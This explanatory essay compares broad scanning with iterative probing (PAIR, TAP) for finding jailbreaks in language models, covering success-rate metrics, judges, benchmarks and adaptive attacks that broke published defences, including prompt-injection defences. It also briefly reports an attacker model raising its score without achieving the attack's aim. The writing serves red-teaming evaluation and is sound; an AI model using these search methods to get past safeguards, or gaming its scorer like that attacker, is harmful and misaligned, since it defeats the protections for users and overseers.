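# Broad scanning and iterative probing in the search for jailbreaks

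## Two ways to search for jailbreaks and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and many add separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Neither safeguard always works, so testers look for jailbreaks before attackers use them. This is part of red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to learn where it fails.

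A tester has limited access to the model and must decide how to use it. One option is to prepare many attack prompts and try each once across a long list of harmful requests. Another is to pick a few requests and keep revising the attack on each, using the model's replies as a guide. Both methods usually produce a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Readers tend to compare these percentages, but whether the comparison makes sense depends on what each one measures.

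### The parts of a jailbreak test

A test needs a target model, a list of goals, a method for producing prompts, and a judge. The target model is the language model under test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, include its settings in the description of the target, including the standing instructions it runs under and its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. A goal is one harmful request that the attack tries to get the model to answer. The method turns goals into prompts, and the simplest method sends the goal unchanged. Each call to the target model is one query. The judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, reads the reply and decides whether it counts as a success.

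Studies differ widely in how many goals they test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826, sorted into ten categories of harm, against three Anthropic models. Franco used an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker so that the attacker's refusals would not distort the results. Five judge models, each from a different vendor, then reviewed every apparent success, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of them classified the reply as harmful.

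Franco's tests used a second, faster scorer to rate replies during the attack. Its ratings guided the search and determined when it stopped, but were not used in the final count. Guiding the search and counting successes are easy to confuse because some studies use the same model for both. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges also use different definitions of success, so one may accept a reply that another rejects.

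### Why developers and outsiders run these tests

The most obvious reason to search for jailbreaks is to fix the weaknesses they reveal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute, a government body, works with leading AI companies to stress-test their safeguards. Its staff pose as attackers, and one stated aim is to find and fix weaknesses. They look in particular for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests to the same model. A universal jailbreak matters more than a single lucky success because an attacker can use it for many requests.

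Outsiders also test models to compare companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four developers. They worry that a malicious user refused by one model can switch to another. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, instead measures how much worse each model does under attack. Its "resilience gap" is the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack. The same evaluators score both sets of replies. The consortium wants the results to guide repeated fixing and retesting, and to leave records that auditors can use.

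Some tests don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming serves as an existence proof, where a single example of unexpected bad behaviour is enough. How successes are counted becomes important when someone uses the numbers to claim that one model is safer than another, that a defence helped, or that a new attack beats the old ones.

### Scanning, probing and simply trying again

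Broad scanning means trying many prompts once each on many goals, without using the replies to write the next prompt. In one large scan, Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 attack prompts from a stock of known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced red-teamer, and planned to run them against 360 goals. Running every prompt on every goal would have cost too much, so they screened each prompt on a few goals and dropped the weak ones before the full test. They used the replies to decide which prompts to keep, but not to write new ones.

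Iterative probing refines an attack for a given goal over several rounds, using the target's replies or their scores. Each round consists of a prompt, a reply, a score and a revision. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a widely used iterative method, an attacker model reads the target's last refusal and rewrites the prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several candidate prompts at once, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest.

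Timm and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "static" and "dynamic". They call a method dynamic if it searches iteratively against the target, whether or not a language model writes the prompts. Using a model to rephrase a request once, without seeing how the target responds, therefore still counts as scanning.

Repeated sampling is a separate strategy in which the tester tries the same goal many times, with the same or a randomly varied prompt, without using the replies to adjust later attempts. It can succeed because a model's output is partly random, so a prompt that is refused once may get an answer when it is sent again unchanged.

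Repeated sampling is needed to measure how much feedback helps. A prober who uses 20 queries on a goal has two advantages over a scanner who uses one: 20 chances instead of one, and the information in the earlier replies. Comparing the two doesn't show how much each advantage contributes. Repeated sampling with 20 queries gives the same number of chances but doesn't use the earlier replies, so any lead the prober has over it must come from better prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this baseline, in which the unmodified request gets the same settings and the same number of replies as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise want anyone who introduces a new attack and counts the best of many tries to show that it beats plain resampling.

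### Rounds and turns

A turn is one exchange within a conversation. It differs from a round of refinement in what the target model sees. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing attacks that span a conversation, defines the reply at each turn as a response to the new prompt and everything said before it. An attacker can exploit this by spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

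Refinement does not require a multi-turn conversation with the target. The protocol in *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker study every earlier reply before writing the next prompt, but the target receives only the current prompt. Twenty rounds are therefore twenty separate single-turn conversations.

An attack can also have a second turn without using feedback. Some of the prompts that Timm and colleagues tested came with a follow-up message, written in advance and sent after the model's first answer. Other attacks use both multiple turns and feedback. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who has just read a reply can advance to the next turn, retry the current turn with a revised prompt (a new round at the same turn), restart from an earlier turn, or give up.

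A query budget, the largest number of queries to the target that a test allows, is hard to interpret unless the tester explains how the queries are grouped. Twenty queries could be one long conversation, four conversations of five turns, or twenty unrelated prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, treats success in a single attempt, over many attempts, and over many turns as different quantities, and warns against merging them into one curve for a model.

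### What the success rate counts

An attempt is one scored try at a goal, and it may use one query or many. Franco ran PAIR with up to 12 iterations in each of 8 parallel streams, or up to 96 queries, and counted the whole search as one attempt.

ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. ASR per goal is the share of goals that the attack broke at least once. The two are equal if every goal gets one attempt. Otherwise they can differ widely, as one of Franco's results shows. Applying six fixed transformations to each of the 7,826 goals produced 46,956 attempts against the model Opus 4.8, and the judges confirmed 80 of them as successful. Franco divides by attempts and reports 0.17%. Counted per goal, the same results would give about 1.0% if all 80 successes fell on different goals, and about 0.18% if they fell on as few goals as possible.

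ASR@K is the share of goals broken at least once within K tries. He et al. count each query to the target as one try and stop working on a goal after the first success. They plot ASR@K for every K up to the maximum budget. The curve ends early for a fixed list of prompts, because a tester with eight templates, for example, has nothing left to send after the eighth query.

Counting a goal as broken if at least one try succeeds suits an attacker who needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the opposite rule, under which a goal counts as broken only if every try succeeds. The two rules can give very different results. If a prompt that works nine times in ten is tried five times, at least one try will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all five do is only 59%.

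### How the arrangement of queries changes the rate

Under the "at least once" rule, more tries mean a higher rate, and in the simplest case the size of the effect follows from one line of algebra. Let every try at a goal succeed with the same chance p, independently of the others. One try fails with chance 1 − p. All K tries fail with chance (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

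1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each try has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%). With 90 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although no individual try is more effective.

Real tests depart from these assumptions because some goals are much harder than others and near-identical prompts tend to fail together. Iterative probing also departs from them by design, since each revision is meant to raise p. The formula is still a useful baseline because it gives the success rate that extra tries alone would produce.

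Suppose a tester has 1,000 queries, and each has a 2% chance of success whatever the goal and whatever came before. If the tester tries one query on each of 1,000 goals, about 20 goals break, for an ASR per goal of 2%. The tester could instead allow up to 20 queries on each of 50 goals and move on from a goal as soon as it breaks. The chance of breaking a given goal is then 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, so about 17 of the 50 goals break. The target is equally weak in both tests, and the success rate per query is also the same. Because the tester stops early on broken goals, the second test uses only about 830 queries, and 17 successes in 830 queries is 2%. The higher ASR per goal therefore doesn't mean that the second attack was sixteen times as strong or that its target was much less safe.

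| How the tester arranges the 1,000 queries | Goals broken, on average | ASR per goal | Queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on each of 1,000 goals | 20 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Up to 5 on each of 200 goals | 19 | 10% | 961 |
| Up to 20 on each of 50 goals | 17 | 33% | 831 |
| Up to 100 on each of 10 goals | 9 | 87% | 434 |

The headline rate rises from 2% to 87% as the number of broken goals falls from 20 to 9. The example involves no feedback. A prober who reported 33% on those 50 goals would only have matched blind repetition, and would need a clearly higher figure to show that reading the replies had helped.

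### Three views of how to test

Some testers would spend the budget on scanning. Timm and colleagues accept that searches against a live target can work better on the best-defended models, where fixed prompts tend to fail. They left such searches out of their first leaderboard because running one for every combination of prompt and goal would have been too expensive. Fixed prompts let them cover several models and many kinds of harm.

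Others favour iterative probing. Franco argues that a single naive prompt fails increasingly often as models improve, and that the remaining threat comes from adversaries who work against the model's refusals. On this view, a scan mostly measures defences against attacks developers already know about.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published claims that one model is safer or one attack is stronger than another compare success rates that measure different things, or that measure the same thing badly. They say a reader has to establish what each rate estimates before asking which is higher.

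## The case for broad scanning

The argument for broad scanning rests on four premises. A model's weaknesses differ from one subject to another, so a test that covers many subjects finds more kinds of weakness. A fixed set of prompts lets a tester give the same test to every model and every new release. The tester knows the cost before starting. And a test with thousands of goals measures the success rate with a narrow margin of error. All four premises are fairly sound, but together they don't prove that a model with a low success rate is safe.

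### How a scanner works

In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe a free scanner of the same name, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. They modelled it on Nmap. Nmap maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses, and garak does much the same with prompts.

A scan starts from a library of probes. Each probe tests for one kind of weakness, and a run can send thousands of prompts. NVIDIA's current documentation, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, reports more than 190 probes. Only some are jailbreaks; others test for invented facts or leaked training data. The tester picks some probes or runs all the active ones, and can have the program paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts first. A component called a generator then sends each prompt to the target, which may be a bare model or an application with filters around it.

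Detectors score the replies. Some search for a telltale string of characters, and others are classifiers (models trained to recognise a type of output, such as toxic text). At the end, garak writes a full log, a log of the hits, and a summary that groups results by category and lists the most successful probes first in each group.

By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt and reports the failure rate per attempt, counting each reply as one attempt. This adds a little repeated sampling to the scan. garak also has adaptive probes, which write new prompts in response to the target's replies, so only its stored prompts are broad scanning in the strict sense. Derczynski and colleagues included the adaptive probes because a fixed plan makes an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what users might type.

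### Coverage of subjects and of prompts

Models' weaknesses differ by subject. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the average share of safe replies was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Someone who tested only misinformation would have thought the models almost always safe. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations on 15 open-weight models. The models complied with 18.9% of the fraud requests and 11.6% of the cyberattack requests, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Franco's tests of Opus 4.8 in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) show a similar spread, with adaptive search reaching a success rate of 18.6% on child safety and 11.4% on cybersecurity.

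A scan covers only what testers thought to include. Derczynski and colleagues call vulnerabilities an open class and say that nobody can know the full set, even for a single model. They picture testing as a grid, with attack strategies on one axis and possible weaknesses on the other. A scan can be wide on one axis and narrow on the other, and thousands of goals don't help much if the tester asks for all of them in the same way.

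In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used the same short piece of text with every request. A scan with that text in its library would have found the weakness almost at once, but one without it could have covered every subject and still shown the model refusing nearly every request.

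Breadth isn't exclusive to scanning either, since a designer can reward an automated attacker for finding varied weaknesses.

### The same test for every model

Before 2024, most researchers tested jailbreaks in their own way. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work. One overlooked setting was how long a reply the tester let the target model write. Changing that length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, enough to make comparisons between papers nearly meaningless.

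HarmBench standardises the reply length, the goals and the judging. It has 510 goals, 400 text-only and 110 involving images. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found no attack or defence that worked well everywhere. They also set aside 410 goals as a test set and asked developers not to tune attacks or defences on it.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller benchmark with 100 goals in ten categories. It pairs each goal with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that refuse anything containing an alarming word. It also includes a standard judge and a published collection of attack prompts with the replies they produced. Both benchmarks standardise the goals and the scoring but allow any attack, including iterative ones, whereas a broad scan also fixes the prompts.

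Fixed prompts are especially useful for comparing one release with the next. Cisco, the networking company, suggests that developers publish success rates by type of attack for every release and hold back a deployment if the results on the most important procedures get worse. An iterative attacker is poorly suited to this comparison because it writes different prompts each time, so a change in the success rate may come from the attacker rather than the model.

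However, the same prompts can be a harder test for some models than for others. A prompt developed against one model may fail on another because the second model needs a different approach. Chao and colleagues likewise want testers to tailor attacks to each defence, because attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. A fixed scan therefore ranks models only on the prompts it uses, and the order could change under attacks built for each model.

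Derczynski and colleagues went so far as to say that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless, because each user configures the scan differently. The project has since softened this position. garak's *Calibration* page explains how to compare a target with a reference group of recent models. For each pairing of a probe with a detector, the program calculates

z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the group) / standard deviation of the group

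Suppose the reference group resists a probe 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the target resists it 75% of the time. The target gets a z-score of +1.5, much better than average, although the probe still works on it one time in four. The reference group also has to change as models improve, and each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### What a known cost buys

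A tester can calculate the cost of a broad scan and request the budget before sending anything. For example, running Arena's 735 requests five times on each of 15 models takes 55,125 runs. With iterative probing, the tester can set a maximum, but the actual cost depends on how many attempts it takes to jailbreak the target.

A broad scan can be expensive even when its cost is known in advance. The 1,500 prompts and 360 goals that Timm and colleagues assembled would have needed at least 540,000 queries per model without screening. Knowing the cost also doesn't help predict what the scan will find. A well-defended model refuses nearly every query, and in Franco's tests fixed templates had almost no success against the Claude models. Those refusals are useful data for comparing models, but they are mostly waste if the purpose is to find a working jailbreak so that someone can fix it.

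### How precise a large scan is

A test uses a sample of goals, so its result will differ somewhat from the rate the tester would get with every goal of that kind. This is sampling error. For a true rate p and a sample of n goals, each tried once, the usual approximation to the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The tutorial site Baeldung gives the general formula for the margin of error. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of goals, so halving it takes four times as many goals. Here is what the formula gives at a true rate of 5%.

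| Number of goals | Successes expected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | ±6.0 points |
| 100 (the size of JailbreakBench) | 5 | ±4.3 points |
| 400 (HarmBench's text goals) | 20 | ±2.1 points |
| 7,826 (Franco's set) | 391 | ±0.5 points |

If a model can be jailbroken on 5% of goals, a test with 50 goals has a margin of error wider than the rate itself. The approximation behind that margin is also poor at this size, since the range it gives starts below zero. The chance that the test finds no jailbreak at all is easier to interpret. It is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With 7,826 goals, a tester can tell a 5% rate from a 6% rate.

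A small scan is enough when the result is extreme. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). If the true success rate had been 94%, all 50 would have worked less than one time in twenty, so 50 prompts were enough to show that the model was badly defended.

The margin covers only sampling error. The judge also makes mistakes, which a bigger sample doesn't reduce. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 examples. The judge they chose counted 11.6% of the harmless replies as successes and missed 5.5% of the real successes. A simple judge that looked for set phrases counted 64.2% of the harmless replies as successes.

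Suppose a tester uses their chosen judge on 7,826 replies, of which 5% are real successes. The judge would accept about 370 of the 391 real successes and about 862 of the other replies. The reported rate would be 15.7%, with a margin of error of only 0.8 points, which excludes the true rate. This example probably overstates the problem for an ordinary scan, because the 300 examples included many deliberately confusing ones and most replies in a scan are plain refusals. Still, when the true rate is low, refusals mistaken for successes can outnumber the real successes even if the judge misjudges only a small share of refusals. Franco's rule that four of five judges must agree is one way to deal with this.

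garak has the same difficulty with its detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* grades them by combining precision, the share of reported hits that are real, with recall, the share of real hits that the detector finds. A detector with 80% on both measures earns the grade "good", although one in five of its reported hits is false.

The formula also assumes that the goals are independent, but large collections often contain near-copies, so the number of goals is at best an upper limit on the effective sample size. If Franco's 7,826 goals came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, they would be as informative as 783 independent goals, and the margin would be 1.5 points. This hypothetical case is extreme, but Chao and colleagues did find duplicates in many existing sets of goals.

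### Two scans from late 2026

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a scan by Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers. In September 2026 its staff ran 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and used 20 tactics to win the model's cooperation. A language model judged the replies, and a reply counted as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on.

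The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the 1,849 prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations each. The margin of error is about 2.3 points at 44% and half a point at 1%, so sampling error can't explain these gaps, and judge error is unlikely to explain the largest of them. The scan took about 11,000 queries, and its results are useful to a company choosing among these models or a government worried about what attackers can download.

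The scan is less informative about determined attackers. Oathout and colleagues note that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, which a test of single messages can't capture. They also advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers use it that way.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index lists 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four are public, and the company wrote the fifth to test whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. One of the public evaluations adapts *FORTRESS*, for which Knight, Deshpande and colleagues had experts write 1,010 adversarial prompts, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for scoring the reply.

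The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the first. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would top a list based on refusals alone. This makes the index more useful to buyers but a worse measure of jailbreak resistance, since a model can lose points for being too cautious. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, because the right answer in those areas depends on judgement or context. Privacy was among the weakest subjects in the 20-model study, so even a broad index can miss an area where models do badly.

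Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But a gap between an open and a closed model may then come from the filters as much as from the models' training.

### A public jailbreak that still worked

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example of what scanning catches. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused all their direct requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then used an unchanged jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it had a 100% success rate in every domain.

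Finding this took no refinement. The prompt was public, and anyone who had saved it could have run it against the new model in minutes. Two other attacks, which needed more preparation, did no better, at 99.6% each. DeepSeek could have run the same check before release, when it would have mattered most, because a developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

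DeepSeek later commissioned an outside assessment of a newer version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings. Stan (2026) writes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that users could still get around the safeguards.

### When developers know the prompts

A fixed test becomes less useful once it is published, because its prompts can end up in a model's training data by accident and developers can train against them on purpose. Chao and colleagues offer their store of attack prompts partly as training material for defences, and a model that has learned to refuse a thousand known jailbreaks is safer than one that hasn't. But using the same jailbreaks to measure the model's safety can mislead. A low success rate may show only that the old attacks no longer work, and a slightly different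 prompt might still succeed.

Derczynski and colleagues call the process dataset rot. Scores keep rising while less and less of the dataset reflects real use, until a high score is weak evidence about current risks. HarmBench has aged in this way, at least when testers send its goals as direct requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which covers 81 models on the 400 text goals, now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the models well.

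I think this is the most serious objection to broad scanning, because it undermines the premise about repeating the same test.

This doesn't apply equally to all models, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on a jailbreak that had been public since the previous model. Some developers evidently don't train against known attacks, so an old library of jailbreaks can still find vulnerabilities in their models.

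Prompts age more slowly if testers keep them secret, and a low break rate is better evidence of robustness when the attacks are unpublished than when they are famous. Knight and colleagues published only 500 of their 1,010 prompts. The security company Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data, and draws its attacks from public competitions in which people probe models for prizes. The tracker's chemical misuse test covers 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt will break each one. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

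Keeping the prompts secret prevents outsiders from checking them or repeating the test. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a tester who queries a closed model through its developer's service reveals every prompt to the developer. Replacing the prompts regularly avoids that problem but loses some of the comparability that made a fixed set attractive.

A low success rate on a list of known jailbreaks could mean that the model resists jailbreaks in general or only the ones on the list, and running the same list again can't settle which. A high rate is easier to interpret, because if an old prompt works on a new model, the weakness is there regardless of who already knew about it.

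## The case for iterative probing

One way to test whether a model resists jailbreaks in general is to attack it with prompts that aren't on any existing list, as an iterative prober does. Real attackers don't give up after one refusal, and each refusal gives them some information about what triggered it. If they use that information, they should find jailbreaks that a fixed list misses. A safeguard tested only on fixed attacks would then be weaker than its results suggest. Each step of this argument has both supporting evidence and objections.

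### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bases the first step of the argument on the history of computer security. In that field, a defence counts as robust only if it withstands the strongest attackers, who know its design and have plenty of computing power. Research on image classifiers supports this standard. Defences against subtly altered images kept appearing at leading conferences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of known attacks.

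Nasr and colleagues say that people who build defences for language models have largely forgotten this. Many reuse old jailbreak prompts. Those who run an automated attack tend to use an existing one with a small budget, without adapting it to the defence.

The objection to iterative probing is that many attackers don't adapt. Some just copy a jailbreak from social media, and FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed how well that can work. Nasr and colleagues accept that even the filters they broke can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They also say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A developer who worries mostly about casual misuse may therefore learn more from a scan, while probing matters more against a patient adversary with a dangerous goal.

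### How PAIR works

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR. After each failed prompt, the attacker model receives the target's reply and the judge's score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and produces a new prompt. The attacker has the full history of its attempts in context, but the target receives only the latest prompt.

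PAIR runs several of these searches, called streams, side by side. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most three rounds, which allows up to 90 target queries per goal. They chose many short streams after testing streams of up to 12 rounds. Successes came most often on the first or second query, and each further round added less. In streams longer than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck in a loop and performance fell.

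The title's "twenty queries" refers to the claim that PAIR often needs fewer than 20 queries to find a jailbreak. In the July 2024 revision of the paper, which uses JailbreakBench's 100 goals, PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of goals on the open-weight model Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4. It succeeded for only 4% on Llama-2, 3% on one Claude model and none on another. A successful search took 10 queries on average against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The claim may well be true, since most successful searches can take fewer than 20 queries even when the average is 24.

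However, those averages leave out the goals that PAIR failed to break. If each of the 52 failures on GPT-4 used all 90 queries, the average over all 100 goals was about 58.

The claim that PAIR is efficient also depends on what it is compared with. Chao and colleagues compared it with GCG on the same goals, but GCG, unlike PAIR, needs access to the target's internal calculations, and it used about 256,000 queries per goal. PAIR clearly used far fewer queries. The comparison doesn't show that PAIR was more efficient than sending each goal 90 times unchanged, because nobody ran that baseline.

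### How TAP works

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into TAP, which grows a tree of prompts. With their settings, a round goes like this:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of every prompt it is working on.
2. An evaluator model drops the revisions that no longer ask for the goal, before they reach the target.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
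4. If there is no jailbreak, TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts the next round from those.

The search stops after ten rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues give an upper bound of 400 target queries per goal (4 revisions × 10 prompts × 10 rounds). The true maximum is 340, because the tree starts from a single prompt. The search can send only 4 queries in the first round and 16 in the second, then 40 in each of the remaining eight.

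In their best-known result, on GPT-4o, PAIR jailbroke the model on 78% of goals with an average of 40.3 queries, and TAP did so on 94% with an average of 16.2. Both methods used the same 50 goals, attacker model (Vicuna-13B) and evaluator (GPT-4), and they exchanged similar amounts of text with the target.

PAIR and TAP had different query limits. PAIR evidently stopped at 60 queries, since it broke no goals on Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries there. TAP could use up to 340, although its pruning usually kept it far below that, and it averaged 66 on Llama-2. The difference in limits mattered more on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP broke 60% of goals and PAIR broke 24%, but TAP used 116 queries per goal while PAIR used 55.

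On GPT-4o, the difference was eight goals, 47 against 39. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, the 16-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the gap is only slightly larger than the margin.

The judge may also have inflated TAP's lead. GPT-4 both guided the search and counted the successes, and it counted 13% of the failed replies as successes. By its count, TAP led PAIR by 40 points on GPT-4 Turbo. When Mehrotra and colleagues judged the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, the lead was 18 points.

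### Breadth inside the search

PAIR and TAP both combine breadth, from streams and branches, with depth, from rounds. Testers can change the balance a great deal and still call the method by the same name. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, cut both searches to 25 queries per goal. Franco's version of PAIR had almost the same maximum number of queries as the original but four times as many rounds.

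| Search | Breadth | Rounds | Maximum queries per goal | Maximum queries before any feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, original settings | 30 streams | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| PAIR, Franco's settings | 8 streams | 12 | 96 | 8 |
| PAIR, 25-query version | 5 streams | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| TAP, original settings | 4 revisions each of up to 10 prompts | 10 | 340 | 4 |
| TAP, 25-query version | 7 prompts, then 3 revisions each of the best 2 | 4 | 25 | 7 |

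The last column counts the first prompt in each stream or branch, which the attacker model must write before seeing a reply. In the original PAIR, these prompts make up as much as a third of the budget.

Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much breadth contributes to TAP by removing it. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full version of TAP broke 84% of goals. A version that wrote only one revision at a time broke 48%, even though they ran it 40 times on each goal and counted any success. PAIR broke 44%, so most of TAP's advantage over it came from having several revisions to choose from. That choice depends on how the target replied, so breadth alone doesn't explain the gain.

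Dropping off-topic prompts mostly saved queries. Without that step, TAP used 55 queries per goal instead of 23. Its success rate also fell, to 72%, possibly because off-topic prompts took up places among the ten that TAP kept.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

The second step of the argument is that replies contain useful information. Nasr and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained an attacker model against a defence called Data Sentinel. The attacker's early prompts all failed, but partway through training it found a few that had some success, and it then improved them quickly.

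If attackers learn only whether they succeeded, every failure looks the same, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search becomes essentially random. Their own search used the text of the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 as feedback. Attackers would learn almost as little from a model that gives the same short refusal to every harmful request as they would from being told only that they had failed.

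In an experiment that raises a further doubt, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with a fixed attacker model and varied the strength of the judge inside the loop. Stronger judges rated replies more accurately, but the share of goals achieved within 25 tries hardly changed. A better judge helped only when the tester had to pick the single most promising prompt. So the quality of the scores seems to do little to improve PAIR's next prompt. The text of the reply might still help, since the attacker model received it in every version of the experiment. TAP relies more heavily on scores, because it uses them to choose which prompts to keep.

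Scores can also mislead. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model learned to raise its score without achieving the aim of the attack, so the researchers checked every reported success by hand.

### Jailbreaks that a fixed list misses

Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten popular jailbreak templates written by people. On GPT-4, the templates succeeded on an average of 3% of goals, and PAIR succeeded on 48%. PAIR had an advantage in this comparison because it could make up to 90 queries per goal, whereas the 3% is an average for single templates. But even if each template had succeeded on different goals, the ten together would have reached only about 30%, so PAIR must have succeeded on some goals that all of them missed. We can't conclude the same for Gemini Pro, where the templates averaged 17% and together could have covered every goal on which PAIR succeeded.

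Panfilov and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They included a form of scanning called PAP, in which the attacker model rewrites each goal in 25 ways without seeing any replies. PAIR and TAP had the same budget of 25 queries and did better overall, with TAP the best of all.

On the better-protected targets, though, PAP was often the more successful attack. This counts against the case for probing, which is supposed to be strongest where simple prompts fail. But the evidence is limited, because Panfilov and colleagues didn't run PAP on closed models, and PAP's prompts differ from PAIR's in other ways besides their lack of feedback.

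### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The last step in the argument is that fixed tests overrate safeguards. Even the PAIR paper tested defences with fixed prompts, by finding jailbreaks on undefended models and then sending the same prompts to defended ones. On GPT-3.5, a defence called SmoothLLM reduced the success rate from 51% to 10%. The attacker model did not revise its prompts against SmoothLLM, so the 10% may well be too low.

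Nasr and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker gets that chance. They took 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Only two of the 12 tests used jailbreak goals. The others concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The two jailbreak defences were RPO, which adds protective text to the model's instructions, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The adaptive attack succeeded on HarmBench's goals 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

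That attack went well beyond PAIR. It ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each goal, or 160 attempts, and trained the attacker model across sessions. The attacker model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Its score used the probabilities that the target assigns to words, which most users of a closed model can't see. The result shows that a well-informed attacker can break these defences, but not that an ordinary user could.

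Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools such as email and calendars. They compared one fixed attack template with an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario. The median in the table below covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Target and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
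|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
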